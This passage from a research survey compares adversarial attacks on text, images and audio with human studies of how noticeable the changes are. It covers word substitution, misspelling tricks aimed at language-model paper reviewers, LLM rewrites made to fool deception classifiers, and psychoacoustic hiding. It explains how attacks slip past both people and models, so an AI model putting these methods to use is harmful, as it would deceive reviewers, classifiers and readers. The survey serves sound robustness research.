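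The relationship with size reverses when comparing the failures of BAE and the genetic algorithm, as BAE changed fewer words but lost more than twice as much naturalness. Grammar is a likely reason. Mozes and colleagues ran the grammar checker LanguageTool on all the texts and found that 92% of BAE's texts had more errors than the originals, compared with 37% of the genetic algorithm's.

Both effects appear in the review about "one of the dullest movies", which originally scored 4.5 for naturalness. In the passage that Mozes and colleagues print, SememePSO changed only "dullest" to "deepest", and the review scored 4.3. BAE changed the same word to "liest", which isn't a word, and the review scored 3.7. The genetic algorithm's version scored 1.5. It left "dullest" alone but changed four other words, ending the sentence with "always observed" instead of "ever seen".

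### The same number of changes in long and short texts

In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) measured something closer to suspicion by asking workers how possible it was that a machine had replaced some of a text's words. Five workers rated each text from 1 to 5. The texts were 100 altered film reviews, 100 altered news items and the originals of both. The attack uses the victim model's internals to choose the dictionary synonym that moves a text furthest towards the wrong label.

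| | Film reviews | News items |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 258 | 43 |
| Words changed | about 3% | 15–16% |
| Changed words (estimate) | 8 | 7 |
| Score for originals | 2.59 | 2.18 |
| Score for altered texts | 3.14 | 3.16 |

The score rose by 0.98 for news and 0.55 for film reviews. Meng and Wattenhofer expected a larger effect for news because the attack changed a higher percentage of the words. But the number of changed words was about the same in both, so the two increases should have been similar if only the number mattered.

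Part of the gap arises because the unaltered film reviews already looked more suspicious than the unaltered news texts, which left less room for an increase. The altered texts of both kinds ended up with almost the same score. To allow for the different starting points, we can convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and treat them as probabilities, although they aren't. The formula then gives a q of about 3% for film reviews and 6% for news.

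Readers probably pay less attention to each word of a long text. A separate task in the same study supports this. Workers rated how similar two texts were, and some pairs were identical, which should have scored 5. Identical news items averaged 4.96, but identical film reviews averaged only 4.13, which means many workers hadn't read the long reviews closely enough to notice they were identical.

The kind of writing may also affect how suspicious a changed word looks. One altered news item opens with "Osaka school slayer" instead of "Osaka school killer", an odd choice for a news agency, whereas "ennui" in place of "boredom" fits the style of a film review.

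A limit on the number of changed words that suits short texts would therefore be too strict for long ones. A percentage limit is too lenient for long texts, because 15% of a long review is almost 40 words. Even at a q of 3%, the formula gives 77% suspicion after 40 changes.

### Fewer words or better words

Morris and colleagues largely succeeded in making an attack less suspicious. They first measured how suspicious TextFooler's output was. Workers saw a shuffled mix of real and altered film reviews, averaging 20 words, and decided whether each was "real or computer-altered", giving ten answers for each of 100 altered reviews.

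The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They suspected the text in 570 of 1,000 answers about altered texts and 186 of 1,000 answers about originals. TextFooler had changed 18.9% of the words, or just under four per review. These figures give a q of about 16% in the formula.

The team then built TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler. It searches for replacements in the same way but has tighter filters, which the researchers set by asking people.

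- For single words, workers rated whether swapping one word for another would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence. Based on their answers, the researchers raised the minimum cosine between the two word vectors from 0.5 to 0.9.
- For whole texts, the researchers generated examples at five similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning, so that became the limit.
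- For grammar, LanguageTool rejected any replacement that introduced an error.

The grammar filter addressed errors that could reveal that a text had been altered. TextFooler and the genetic algorithm had made mistakes that people rarely make. Across 3,115 altered texts, LanguageTool found 123 errors like "want to knew", compared with 2 in the originals. It also found 294 cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", up from 20.

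| Short film reviews | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 18.9% | 11.1% |
| Meaning kept (1–5) | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Texts with new grammar errors | 28.3% | 0% |
| Readers' accuracy at spotting alterations | 69.2% | 58.8% |
| Attack success rate | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Readers became much worse at spotting the changes, but the attack now failed on nearly nine reviews in ten. (Elsewhere the paper gives TextFooler's success rate as 91.1%, which makes the drop slightly larger.) The word filter caused most of the drop. Removing it and keeping the other two raised the success rate to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence filter raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar checker raised it to just 11.6%. Once the other filters are in place, avoiding grammar errors barely lowers the attack's success rate.

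TFAdjusted changed fewer words and also chose better ones, and the survey measured only their combined effect on suspicion. The lower suspicion therefore can't be credited to the smaller number of changed words alone. The two causes are hard to separate because, in the formula, a fall in n and a fall in q have almost the same effect.

If workers again suspected 18.6% of the originals, an accuracy of 58.8% means that they suspected 36% of TFAdjusted's texts, down from 57% for TextFooler's. Assuming the formula holds, we can roughly estimate how much of this drop came from changing fewer words and how much from choosing better ones. Cutting the changed words from 3.8 to 2.2 while keeping q at 16% would lower suspicion to 44%. The other eight points would then come from better words, with q falling to about 10%. A different formula, such as the one for readers who need two odd words to become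 suspicious, would give a different split.

The two attacks also succeeded on different reviews. Jin and colleagues' milder similarity filter had made TextFooler change slightly more words, but the attack still succeeded on most texts. TFAdjusted failed on the difficult reviews, which then dropped out of the average. The remaining reviews needed only one or two careful changes, and they may have been unusual from the start.

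Changing the search method while keeping the strict filters doesn't help separate the two causes either. Morris and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm's search with TFAdjusted's filters. It changed 11.0% of the words, and readers spotted its alterations with 56.9% accuracy. Both figures are close to TFAdjusted's.

One pair of examples comes closer to a controlled comparison. The researchers printed ten randomly chosen reviews with the output of both attacks, and TFAdjusted succeeded on only one, a film review that BERT had labelled negative with just 61% confidence. In the phrase "some clever bits", TextFooler replaced "bits" with "smithereens" and TFAdjusted replaced it with "traits". Both attacks changed only one word, but "smithereens" is far more likely to make a reader stop.

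A hundred such pairs, rated by readers, would measure the effect of word choice, though not the effect of number.

### Small changes that stand out

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, tested a wider range of changes on scientific papers. They studied whether authors could trick language models into giving their papers higher review scores. They also recruited 31 master's and doctoral students who knew the field as human readers.

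In one task, the students saw an altered paper next to a clean one and had to say which was altered, or that they couldn't tell. In the other, they saw only an altered paper, learned which type of attack had produced it, and had to find the altered paragraph.

| Attack | Type of change | Characters changed | Chose the right paper | Couldn't tell | Found the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PuncAttack | punctuation inside words | 0.7% | 88% | 41% | 69% |
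| DeepWordBug | misspellings | 0.9% | 62% | 55% | 96% |
| TextFooler | word substitution | 7.6% | 63% | 45% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | word substitution | 13.6% | 50% | 72% | 8% |
| StyleAdv | rewriting in Biblical style | 131% | 73% | 24% | 21% |

The figures for finding the paragraph run almost opposite to the size of the change. DeepWordBug altered less than 1% of the characters, and nearly everyone found the paragraph. BERT-Attack altered fifteen times as many, and almost nobody did. (StyleAdv can exceed 100% because the measure counts every inserted and deleted character.)

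In the example sentences, DeepWordBug changed "conjunction" to "conjufraction", and PuncAttack changed it to "c&onjunction". TextFooler used "paragon" for a machine-learning model. BERT-Attack changed "implicit" to "explicit", which reverses a technical claim but looks normal in a paper because the wrong word fits its context, as "Moses" does in a question about the ark.

The accuracy figures leave out students who couldn't tell, and the groups were small. The published percentages match 29 answers per attack. For BERT-Attack, that means only eight students chose a paper, and four of them chose correctly. The results for finding the paragraph are more reliable, because 24 of 25 students found it for DeepWordBug and only 2 of 26 did for BERT-Attack, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

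Some of that gap comes from the task. A student who knows the paper contains misspellings can scan for them without following the argument, while finding a bad synonym takes careful reading. The size figures cover only the altered sentences, so they don't show how much of each paper the attack changed.

Before this study, Meng and Wattenhofer thought readers would probably recognise misspelling attacks because they often produce invalid words, while Morris and colleagues thought a few misspellings might arouse no suspicion. Both views can be right, because readers easily spot a typing error but, outside an experiment, usually blame the author's typing. In the formula, q is therefore high for noticing the error and low for suspecting an attack. An ampersand in the middle of a word looks less like a typing error, which may be why PuncAttack did worst when students compared two papers.

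Look-alike characters can bring q close to zero, depending on the character and the typeface, and characters that don't show on screen bring it to exactly zero. When q is zero, suspicion stays at f however many changes the attacker makes, so limiting the number of changes doesn't protect the reader.

### Rewriting the whole text

By contrast, a language model can rewrite a text fluently, replacing most of the words without leaving an odd one. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, used OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o to rewrite invented stories about people's lives so that they would seem true.

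In their first experiment, readers rated stories from 0 (completely deceptive) to 10 (completely truthful). The readers knew that some stories were made up, but learned only afterwards that a language model had rewritten some of them. The invented stories averaged 6.13 in their original form and 6.34 and 6.50 in two rewritten versions, so rewriting had not made readers more distrustful.

In a later check, 244 other people read a short summary of the events and rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how realistically a story followed from it. Original stories averaged 3.89, and two kinds of rewrite averaged 3.83 and 3.85.

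One original text about a trip to Italy begins "Me and me wife rented a log cabin" and later mentions "site seeing". The rewrite corrects these to "my wife and I" and "sightseeing". In the formula, changes can only add suspicion, but these changes removed mistakes that might have caused it, so a rewritten text could look less suspicious than the original.

People who rewrite by hand don't necessarily do better. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked people and Llama 3.3, an older open model from Meta, to rewrite true stories to seem false to a classifier, or false stories to seem true, while keeping the meaning and roughly the same length.

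Human and Llama rewrites differed clearly on 22 of 30 measures of language, and Llama generally changed the stories more. But when 349 raters compared the rewrites with summaries of the original events, only the human rewrites seemed less realistic than the originals. The researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, about a quarter of the total, and none of Llama's.

Large changes also worked well for making false stories pass as true. Within ten attempts, Llama's changes led the classifier to label 91% of the false stories true, compared with 53% for people's changes. A single paraphrase, with no instruction to deceive, was enough for 35% of them. Llama's changes almost never led the classifier to label a true story false.

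These ratings measure realism and apparent honesty, not suspicion. A reader may find a story believable and still think a chatbot wrote it. One of Llama's rewrites describes a breakfast with a niece and ends by praising the chance to "create lasting memories". No single word in it is wrong, but the whole passage sounds like an advertisement. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with StyleAdv. Most students who chose between the two papers picked the right one, but few could find the altered paragraph.

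For rewrites like these, the number of changed words is a poor guide to suspicion. It makes more sense to treat the rewrite as one change, with a single probability that the reader recognises the style. Neither Kleinberg and colleagues nor Pfründer and colleagues asked readers whether a machine had altered the stories, so their results give no estimate of that probability. It probably varies widely with how much machine-written prose the reader has seen.

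## Perturbation size and human judgement in images

Researchers can alter the same image in the same way at several strengths and see how people's answers change. Text studies have rarely done this, because the texts with the most replacements tend to be the ones that were hardest to attack. Image studies therefore isolate the effect of perturbation size better, although many have few participants and most test only whether people notice a change.

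### Measuring distance in pixels

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Researchers mostly use three measures of how far an altered image is from its original: the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the largest change to any single pixel. The table applies all three to a four-pixel image whose original values are 100, 120, 140 and 160.

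| Altered values | Changed pixels | Euclidean distance | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 120, 140, 200 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 120, 140, 160, 180 | 4 | 40 | 20 |
| 102, 122, 142, 162 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The top two versions are the same Euclidean distance from the original, but one has a single bright spot and the other is slightly lighter all over. The bottom version changes four times as many pixels as the top one, but hardly anyone would notice the changes. Researchers write the three measures as L0, L2 and L∞.

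Epsilon, the budget of an image attack, usually limits how much each value in the image can change. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and researchers often divide these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. An epsilon of 8/255 then lets the attack raise or lower each value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and the attack can change any number of values.

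The same epsilon allows very different Euclidean distances at different resolutions. A 32 by 32 pixel image has 3,072 colour values. If each value changes by 8/255, the Euclidean distance is (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.7. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, it is about 12.2. Euclidean distance is therefore hard to interpret without the image's resolution, just as a count of changed words is hard to interpret without the length of the text.

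### What people notice at each budget

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed each of 330 participants ten bird photographs in five versions: the original and copies attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants judged whether each of the 50 images was perturbed. They almost always missed the smallest changes but caught most of the images attacked at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255.

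The study's design probably raised these rates. Participants had already seen an example of an 8/255 attack next to an unaltered image, so they knew what to look for. Four in five of the images were altered, and each bird came up five times, so people could remember a cleaner copy. But these conditions applied at every budget, so they don't explain why detection rose so steeply.

In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) attacked programs that locate a person's joints in a picture. They showed 36 people 31 pairs of images, with the original on the left and the attacked version on the right. Participants rated each pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference that wasn't annoying, and 3 if the difference was annoying.

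The mean rating rose steadily with epsilon. Shah and colleagues also converted the ratings into probabilities by assuming that they follow a bell curve, which suits a three-point scale badly. If p is the share of ratings that were 2 or 3, and a is the share that were 3, then

mean rating = 1 + p + a.

Since a must be between 0 and p, the mean alone shows that p was at least (mean − 1)/2 and at most mean − 1 or 100%, whichever is lower.

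| Epsilon (steps out of 255) | Mean rating | Published probability of a visible difference | Range implied by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1% | 7–14% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1% | 8–15% |
| 4 | 1.44 | 17% | 22–44% |
| 8 | 1.96 | 48% | 48–96% |
| 16 | 2.54 | 78% | 77–100% |
| 32 | 2.86 | 98% | 93–100% |

People therefore noticed a difference at small budgets, and were annoyed by one at large budgets, more often than the published probabilities suggest. At an epsilon of 16, the published probability of an annoying difference is 25%, but a mean rating of 2.54 is possible only if at least 54% of the ratings were 3.

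Two later studies found that people noticed less at similar budgets. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) presents an attack that alters photographs of faces to stop image generators from learning to imitate them. Volunteers who tried to pick out the altered faces did no better than chance at a budget of 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255.

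*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests an attack called M-Attack-V2 on large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Participants sorted 25 altered and 25 clean images. They recognised 42% of the altered images when the perturbation budget (epsilon) was 16 and 27.4% when it was 8. At 8, they also mistook more of the clean images for altered ones, so some of the 27.4% was probably guesswork.

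The detection rate at a budget of 8 thus ranges from about a quarter to over 80%, depending on the attack, the pictures and the instructions, and no single epsilon marks the point where changes become visible. Some researchers also allow budgets that people would notice in almost any setting. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) released 216,000 attacked images in *RAID* for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. A third have a budget of 32/255, at which raters in the study by Shah and colleagues nearly always reported a visible difference.

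### The budget allowed and the budget spent

Epsilon is only an upper limit on perturbation size, and attacks differ in how close they come to it. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) compares four attacks on a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Each attack altered one photograph of a matching pair until the system no longer recognised the match.

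Mechanical Turk workers were then shown two example faces, one unaltered and one attacked with the largest budget, an epsilon of 50. They went on to judge a mix of altered and unaltered faces, answering for each that it had been digitally altered, that it hadn't, or that they couldn't tell. Eleven workers judged each image, and the majority verdict counted. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for two of the attacks, NES and Square, and the average Euclidean distance each attack moved the images.

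| Epsilon | NES: correct verdicts | NES: distance | Square: correct verdicts | Square: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 4.5 | – | – |
| 12 | 47% | 4.7 | 71% | 8.5 |
| 14 | 56% | 5.4 | 60% | 10.0 |
| 16 | 64% | 5.4 | 95% | 11.6 |
| 18 | 61% | 5.7 | 99% | 13.2 |
| 20 | 60% | 5.9 | 97% | 15.0 |
| 25 | 68% | 6.6 | – | – |
| 30 | 66% | 7.1 | – | – |
| 50 | 82% | 9.1 | – | – |

(Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues do not give the unit of their epsilon, so these budgets can't be compared with 8/255.)

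Square always uses the full perturbation budget, while NES stops as soon as the system gives the wrong answer and so uses only part of it. At an epsilon of 18, Square changed the images more than twice as much as NES did, and the workers' judgements were almost always right.

The gap between the attacks shrinks when they are compared by distance instead of budget. At its two smallest budgets, Square moved the images by 8.5 and 10.0, and 71% and 60% of verdicts were correct. At its largest budget, NES moved them by 9.1, and 82% were correct. Square therefore seems easy to see mainly because it changes the images so much.

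NES also changes the image more when its budget is larger, even though it stops early. Each step is a fixed fraction of epsilon, so a larger budget makes the steps larger, and they can overshoot. But the attack then needs fewer queries, with the average falling from 5,287 at an epsilon of 10 to 905 at 50. Attacks on text make a similar trade when they have few queries and replace more words than they need to.

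Majority votes make individual workers look more perceptive than they were. If eleven people vote independently and each is right 63% of the time, the majority is right about 82% of the time. That rises to 99% if each person is right about 81% of the time. One person scrolling past the altered photograph would therefore be easier to fool than the table suggests.

Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that no attack both succeeded every time and escaped notice. Another of their attacks, Bandits, came very close. With an epsilon of 20, it fooled the system on 99.8% of the pairs, and the workers judged only 54% of the images correctly.

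### The same limit with different patterns

The pattern of a change also affects how visible it is. In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), 127 people rated how heavily they thought images had been altered. Each attack could change any pixel value by up to 5% of the full range. SimBA-DCT, which adds smooth, wave-like patterns, received ratings close to those of the original images. More than half the participants rated the changes made by Square and by plain SimBA, which alters individual pixels, as "very much visible". The 5% limit applied only to the largest change in any one value, so the attacks may also have differed in total distance.

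Patch attacks confine their changes to one area of the picture, so their visibility depends partly on where that area is. *IAP* (2025) presents a patch attack designed to place its changes where they are inconspicuous. The 28 people who took part in its user study all had a background in machine learning, and most knew about adversarial examples. They compared altered images with clean ones and could also answer that both looked clean. They identified the altered image in 94.5% of pairs for another attack, MPGD, but in only 4.2% for IAP.

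Comparisons like these can mislead when the task forces people to choose. In a further test of M-Attack-V2, ten participants looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks with an epsilon of 16. All 40 were perturbed, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to select those 20. Participants selected 84% of the AnyAttack images, 54% of the SSA-CWA images, and about 30% of the images from each of the two versions of M-Attack.

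Because everyone had to select half of the images, the four rates had to average 50%, however visible the attacks were. The result shows that M-Attack's images looked cleaner than those from AnyAttack, but not that people would miss 70% of M-Attack's images.

### When the picture no longer fits its label

An attack within a standard budget can also change a picture so that its original label no longer fits. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) built the most robust classifier at the time for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories such as cats, ships and frogs. They attacked the classifier on 10,000 test images with an epsilon of 8/255, and it misclassified 2,629 of them.

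Three members of the research team labelled these 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence in each answer as high or low. GPT-4 labelled them too. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images, or 28%, counted as invalid.

In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human labellers chose the same wrong label as the classifier. The attack had apparently added enough of a different object to the picture for both to misidentify it. In the rest, the attack left nothing that people could clearly recognise.

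The 28% applies only to attacked images that fooled the team's classifier, because the team didn't check the others. If all the others were valid, the rate over the whole test set would be 7%. Some of the 727 may also have been hard to recognise before the attack. The classifier mislabelled about 630 of the 10,000 test images before they were attacked, and these were presumably among the 2,629. But the attack clearly made images harder to recognise, since the three labellers' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals.

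When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the test, the classifier's score rose from 73.7% to 79.5%. A good part of its apparent weakness came from images that people couldn't label correctly either.

The classifier's robustness may have made the images misleading. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that attacks fool people more easily when the victim model was trained to resist attacks. Such a model probably relies more on features that people also use, so an attacker has to alter those features to change its answer.

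Attacks on ordinary models can also affect people's choices. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that people mislabelled subtly altered images when they had little time to look. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that small changes meant for machines can sway human judgement. Someone may therefore choose a different label without noticing the change to the picture.

### Changing the label on purpose

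Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, deliberately looked for changes within the usual budgets that would alter what people see while the model kept its old answer. These are the image counterpart of the antonym edits that Chen, Ji and Evans call obstinate. If f(x) is the model's answer for image x and O(x) is the label people give it, the altered image x′ must satisfy

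f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x), and distance(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The team used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. If the original is an 8, a program searches images of other digits, slightly shifted and rotated, for the closest match, which might be a 3. It groups the pixels that differ into clusters and copies only some of the clusters into the original. Erasing a few strokes may be enough to turn the 8 into a 3. For attacks limited by the largest change to any one pixel, one of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

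Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Type of edit | Digits that changed label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Automatic, few pixels (26 on average in successful edits) | 55% |
| Automatic, largest change 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, largest change 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatic, largest change 0.4 | 37% |
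| By hand, largest change 0.4 | 88% |

At a limit of 0.4, the person changed the label more than twice as often as the program did. Both could alter pixels by up to the same amount, but the person was better at choosing which ones to alter.

These edits expose a flaw in an earlier guarantee. Other researchers had proved that their classifier would keep the correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic edits at that limit, the classifier kept the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-made edits, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that changes of up to 0.4 never alter the true label.

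Training a model to ignore changes also made it ignore the ones that mattered, as in the antonym experiments on text. An undefended network agreed with people on 80% of the successful few-pixel edits, while models designed to resist attacks agreed on 27% to 58%. An earlier version of the work, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), gives the extreme example of a classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. This classifier ignores most small changes, but it also erases any stroke fainter than the cut-off, so an image that people read as a 4 can become identical to a 1.

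Limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are about 77 and 102 steps out of 255, far larger than the limits used for photographs, and digits are unusually simple images. Still, Tramèr and colleagues cite two results on natural images with smaller perturbations. Co and colleagues (2018) made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain with an epsilon of 16/255, and Sharif and colleagues (2018) reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images with changes of 25/255.

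### How far a picture can change before people lose it

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, required a minimum distance between the original and altered images, instead of the usual maximum. The program makes a large, obvious change and adjusts it so that the model stays correct and confident. These images aren't adversarial examples in the sense used here, because the model makes no mistake, but they show how human recognition falls over a wide range of perturbation sizes.

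Five people labelled CIFAR-10 images altered in this way and images with random noise of the same Euclidean distance. They could also answer that they couldn't tell. Dividing each distance by the square root of the number of colour values gives the typical change per value.

| Euclidean distance | Typical change (steps out of 255) | People correct, attack | People correct, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
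| 0 | 0 | 85% | 85% |
| 1 | 5 | 88% | 73% |
| 2.5 | 12 | 88% | 81% |
| 5 | 23 | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 37 | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 55 | 9% | 8% |
| 16 | 74 | 8% | 5% |

Accuracy on attacked images held up at first and then fell sharply. The earlier model, in which a review contains five signs of its verdict, showed the same pattern. Like that review, a picture contains many clues to what it shows.

The study is only a pilot, with 12 to 23 answers for the attacked images at each distance above zero. It can't rule out a fall of several points at small distances, and it doesn't show clearly whether the attack or the noise does more harm.

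Borji also used a second image classifier as a stand-in for people. At a distance of 8, it recognised 64% of the attacked images but only 15% of those with noise. The five people recognised 37% and 44%, respectively. The classifier's results correctly predicted that human recognition would fall, but the people did not share its large advantage on the attacked images.

### The case against pixel distances

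Sharif and colleagues (2018) and Sen and colleagues (2019) surveyed viewers to examine how well pixel distances match human perception. Two pictures can look different despite a small pixel distance, or look the same despite a large one.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the first failure with a photograph of a goldfinch. In one version, a pineapple replaces the bird. In another, random noise covers the whole picture but is too faint to see. Both versions are at the same Euclidean distance from the original. An attacker can remove a small object from a picture and still stay close to the original by this measure.

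A row of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, illustrates the second failure. Shifting the row sideways by one pixel changes every value by the maximum of 255, but the stripes look the same.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2021) proposed limiting attacks by a perceptual distance instead. A trained neural network processes both images, and the distance depends on how much its internal responses differ:

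d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖,

where φ(x) is the list of responses to image x. Such a distance can treat a shifted pattern as nearly unchanged. However, it has the same weakness as the sentence encoders used for text, because φ comes from a network that can make mistakes of its own.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) compared automatic measures of image quality with people's ratings, using attacks that have no limit on pixel distance. Three of the attacks change colours, and the other three (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) use image generators. Each of the 346 participants rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The researchers also ranked the attacks on eight automatic measures and combined each attack's rankings into a score, with higher scores for better quality.

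| Attack | Rating of altered images | Rating of real images | Automatic quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | 17 |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | 0.92 | 21 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | 11 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | 21 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | 19 |
| NCF | −1.69 | 1.03 | 31 |

NCF scored best on the automatic measures, but people found its images the most obviously altered. AdvPP ranked second from last, though its images fooled people best. The measure TOPIQ did better than the rest, but its correlation with people's ratings of individual images rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the attacks.

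Participants recognised altered images from all six attacks, even though the papers introducing such attacks often describe the changes as imperceptible. The victim model may have contributed, because Fazlija and colleagues chose one trained to resist small pixel changes, which may have forced the attacks to alter the images more. Ratings of real photographs also fell when the altered images were convincing. People who saw AdvPP's images gave real photographs a rating of only 0.59, presumably because they had begun to doubt all the images.

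A better measure could narrow the gap with human judgement, but a perfect one may be impossible to construct. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with people's labels if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. With such a distance and at least one labelled example of each label, anyone could label new images correctly by giving each the label of its nearest example. Constructing a perfect distance is therefore as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

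### From pixels to words

The argument about perfect distances also applies to text, because it doesn't depend on pixels. A count of changed words, a perturbation rate or a similarity score could reliably separate harmless changes from harmful ones only if it could also be used to label texts as well as people do.

Visibility thresholds for images don't carry over directly to text. An image attack can make its changes harder to see by spreading them over more values. If it spreads a Euclidean distance D evenly over n values, each one changes by D/√n. For example, changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by eight steps, which is barely visible, gives the same distance as changing only four values by more than 220 steps each. Word substitution has no equivalent, because every replacement is visible.

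The number of changed pixels is therefore the closest image measure to a word count. Tramèr and colleagues' few-pixel digit edits are a better parallel for word attacks than a faint pattern over a whole photograph. These edits were visible, altered about 3% of the pixels on average, and changed the label of more than half the digits.

For both images and text, the maximum change an attack is allowed to make should be distinguished from the change it makes. BERT-Attack's cap of 40% and an epsilon of 20 for faces altered by NES are both maximums, so researchers can infer little from them about what people see. To compare how visible two attacks are, they need the size of the changes that people saw.

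Image researchers have also used experimental designs that would answer open questions about word replacement. A text version of Redgrave and Czajka's experiment would vary the number of replacements between readers. Each reader would see only one version of a text, because people would remember the wording. Following Borji, the experiment could include a control in which a program replaces the same number of randomly chosen words. Comparing the attack with this control would separate the effect of the attack's choices from the effect of the number of changes.

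Fazlija and colleagues also offer a way to test a claim that something has no effect. They treated a gap of up to 0.2 rating points between real and altered images as too small to matter, basing this limit on how much the average rating of real images varied in their first three experiments. An attack counted as imperceptible only if the data ruled out a larger gap, and none of the six attacks met that standard. A study of label agreement could set a similar limit, such as five percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues' claim that size has no impact on validity would probably fail such a test, because their survey could easily have missed a drop that large.

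## Perturbation size in sound, tabular data, graphs and code

People can listen to an altered recording and report what they hear, just as they can look at an altered picture. Loan records and networks of links are harder to judge by eye, so researchers mostly check changes to them with rules or calculations. Experts can read altered source code, but a program can behave exactly as before even if its code looks odd.

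### Sound

A digital recording is a list of numbers that trace a sound wave, often 16,000 of them per second. An attack adds noise to these numbers. Researchers usually give the size of the noise in decibels, relative to the recording. If x is the recording and v the added noise,

relative loudness = 20 log₁₀(peak of v / peak of x).

Noise measures −20 decibels when its peak is a tenth of the recording's peak, and −40 when it is a hundredth. Another common measure, the signal-to-noise ratio, divides the recording's power by the noise's power, so a higher figure means less noise.

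Neither measure accounts for *auditory masking*, in which a louder sound hides a quieter one at a nearby pitch. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 60-decibel tone at 1,000 hertz. While it plays, other sounds near that pitch must be louder than usual to be heard. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard sound that listeners would not hear, and an attack can use it to hide added noise.

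Schönherr and colleagues hid spoken commands in recordings this way and fooled Kaldi, a widely used speech recogniser. In their first listening test, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered recordings, and nobody made out a hidden command.

In the second test, listeners compared altered recordings with the original and rated their quality from 0 to 100. The attack could exceed the estimated hearing threshold by 0, 20 or 40 decibels, or ignore it. Listeners rated the recordings made without the threshold clearly worst. Among the other three settings, only 0 and 40 decibels differed significantly. Schönherr and colleagues explain that a stricter limit forces the attack to run for more rounds, each of which can add noise. Listeners usually rated the original above all the altered versions, so the noise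 was still audible in a direct comparison.

The signal-to-noise ratio was 21.8 decibels for the 20-decibel allowance and 19.4 for the strictest setting, which suggests that the strictest setting was noisier. But listeners rated it slightly higher, although that difference could be due to chance.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared masking with a plain limit on the largest change. Their attack first finds a small change that makes the recogniser transcribe a chosen sentence. It then drops the limit and penalises only the noise that rises above the masking threshold:

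penalty = average over all pitches of max(noise level − masking threshold, 0).

The attack is not penalised for noise below the threshold, even if the noise is loud in absolute terms. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and gave each person one of three tasks. The table compares this attack with an earlier one that used a plain limit. Both attacks fooled the recogniser every time.

| Task | No attack | Attack with masking | Attack with plain limit |
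|---|---|---|---|
| Heard one clip and reported noise | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Heard both versions and picked the original as more natural | – | 66% | 82% |
| Heard two clips and called them identical | 85% | 76% | 24% |

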